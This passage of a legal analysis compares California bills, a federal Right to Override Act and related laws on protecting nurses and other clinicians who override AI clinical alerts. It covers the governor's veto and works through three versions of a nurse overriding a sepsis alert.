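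In April, opposing technology groups, including TechNet, warned the privacy committee that a ban on replacing professional judgement could deter hospitals from using good tools. They pointed out that radiologists already let AI do part of their work. The committee's amendments removed the ban.

### The veto

The governor's stated reason for the veto was narrower than the hospitals' case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the governor objected in the veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside the office's expertise. The message did not discuss the bill's other main provision, which would have prevented hospitals and developers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was the true cause of the harm.

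The bill's drafters had tried to address the objection about expertise. Under the final text, the Commissioner would not have had to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, only on why the employer acted. Courts and licensing boards would have kept their powers.

The two questions are hard to separate. Suppose a hospital says it dismissed a nurse because her override was negligent, and she says her decision was sound and negligence is an excuse. The Commissioner could look at whether the hospital had dismissed other nurses for similar lapses, or whether anyone had mentioned negligence before she complained. If that evidence was inconclusive, the Commissioner would find it difficult to decide whether negligence was the real reason without judging the nurse's care. The governor therefore identified a real problem, but a bill could solve it by letting the Commissioner send the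 clinical question to a licensing board or an independent panel.

A nurse might argue that AB 1979, the law on clinical judgement signed the same day, makes overriding an automated decision a legal right under SB 947. But as Nonalgorithmic explains, AB 1979 places a duty on health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve that judgement. Nobody has yet tested the argument in court.

### A nurse overrides a sepsis alert

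The differences between the texts are easier to see in a single case. A nurse in California gets a sepsis alert for a patient. She examines him, correctly concludes that his fast pulse comes from pain after surgery, and overrides the alert. Three months later the hospital dismisses her because she followed 62% of alerts, below its 80% target. This example assumes that all the laws are in force and that both bills have passed.

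| Law or bill | She was right, but had a low score | She ignored the alert without examining the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Platform Work Directive, Seattle ordinance | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's privacy rules | Little help unless software effectively made the decision | The same |
| SB 947 | A person must corroborate the score, but the override log may be enough | The hospital can dismiss her if the chart confirms the lapse |
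| AB 2575 | Protected if the score was the only reason | Not protected |
| Right to Override Act | Protected | Probably not protected |

The federal bill fits the first version of the case best. She judged the override appropriate, dismissal is an adverse action, and a score based on which alerts she followed and rejected consists entirely of override data. The hospital would have to show that it would have dismissed her without the score, and its dismissal letter would be evidence against that.

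AB 2575 would also protect her, as long as the letter cited only the score. The 80% target would not help the hospital, because a policy that makes staff defer to the software is not a duty under the bill. If the letter had also cited two genuine late arrivals, she could lose.

Neither bill is in force, so a Californian nurse may do better under a law that isn't about AI. Section 1278.5 of the state's Health and Safety Code bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. The law presumes retaliation if a facility that knew of the complaint acts against the employee within 120 days of it. Clicking "override" is probably not a complaint. But if the nurse had also written to the hospital that the alert kept firing for patients in pain, and had been dismissed three months later, the hospital would have to rebut the presumption.

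In a second version of the case, the nurse overrides the alert from the corridor without looking at the patient, who does have sepsis and ends up in intensive care. The hospital dismisses her for failing to assess him. None of the texts clearly protects her job. AB 2575 preserves the standard of care, and the federal bill protects overrides based on professional judgement, which she did not exercise. The hospital can prove its case from the chart and the patient's condition, so the dismissal would stand even if the override were deleted from the file.

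In a third, more difficult version, the nurse examines every patient and gives honest reasons, but she is often wrong about sepsis. Nobody has died yet, and the hospital wants to take her off the ward until she has had more training.

AB 2575 would let the hospital do so if her work fell below the standard of care. Under the federal bill, her overrides count as appropriate because she judged them so, and reassigning her to inappropriate duties counts as an adverse action. The bill makes an exception for malpractice and negligence claims, but those claims normally come after a patient has been harmed. It has no similar exception for an employer that wants to prevent the harm. The hospital could argue that it acted on the results of her assessments and would have done the same without any software. Under the contributing-factor test, it would need clear and convincing evidence of that.

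The hospitals' warning about patient safety is therefore stronger against the federal bill than against the one the governor vetoed. Congress could add AB 2575's standard-of-care clause to the Right to Override Act and keep the contributing-factor test. The hospital could then retrain the nurse who misreads sepsis, after clinicians had reviewed her patients' charts. If it dismissed the nurse who had a low score but made the correct diagnosis, it would still have to explain why.
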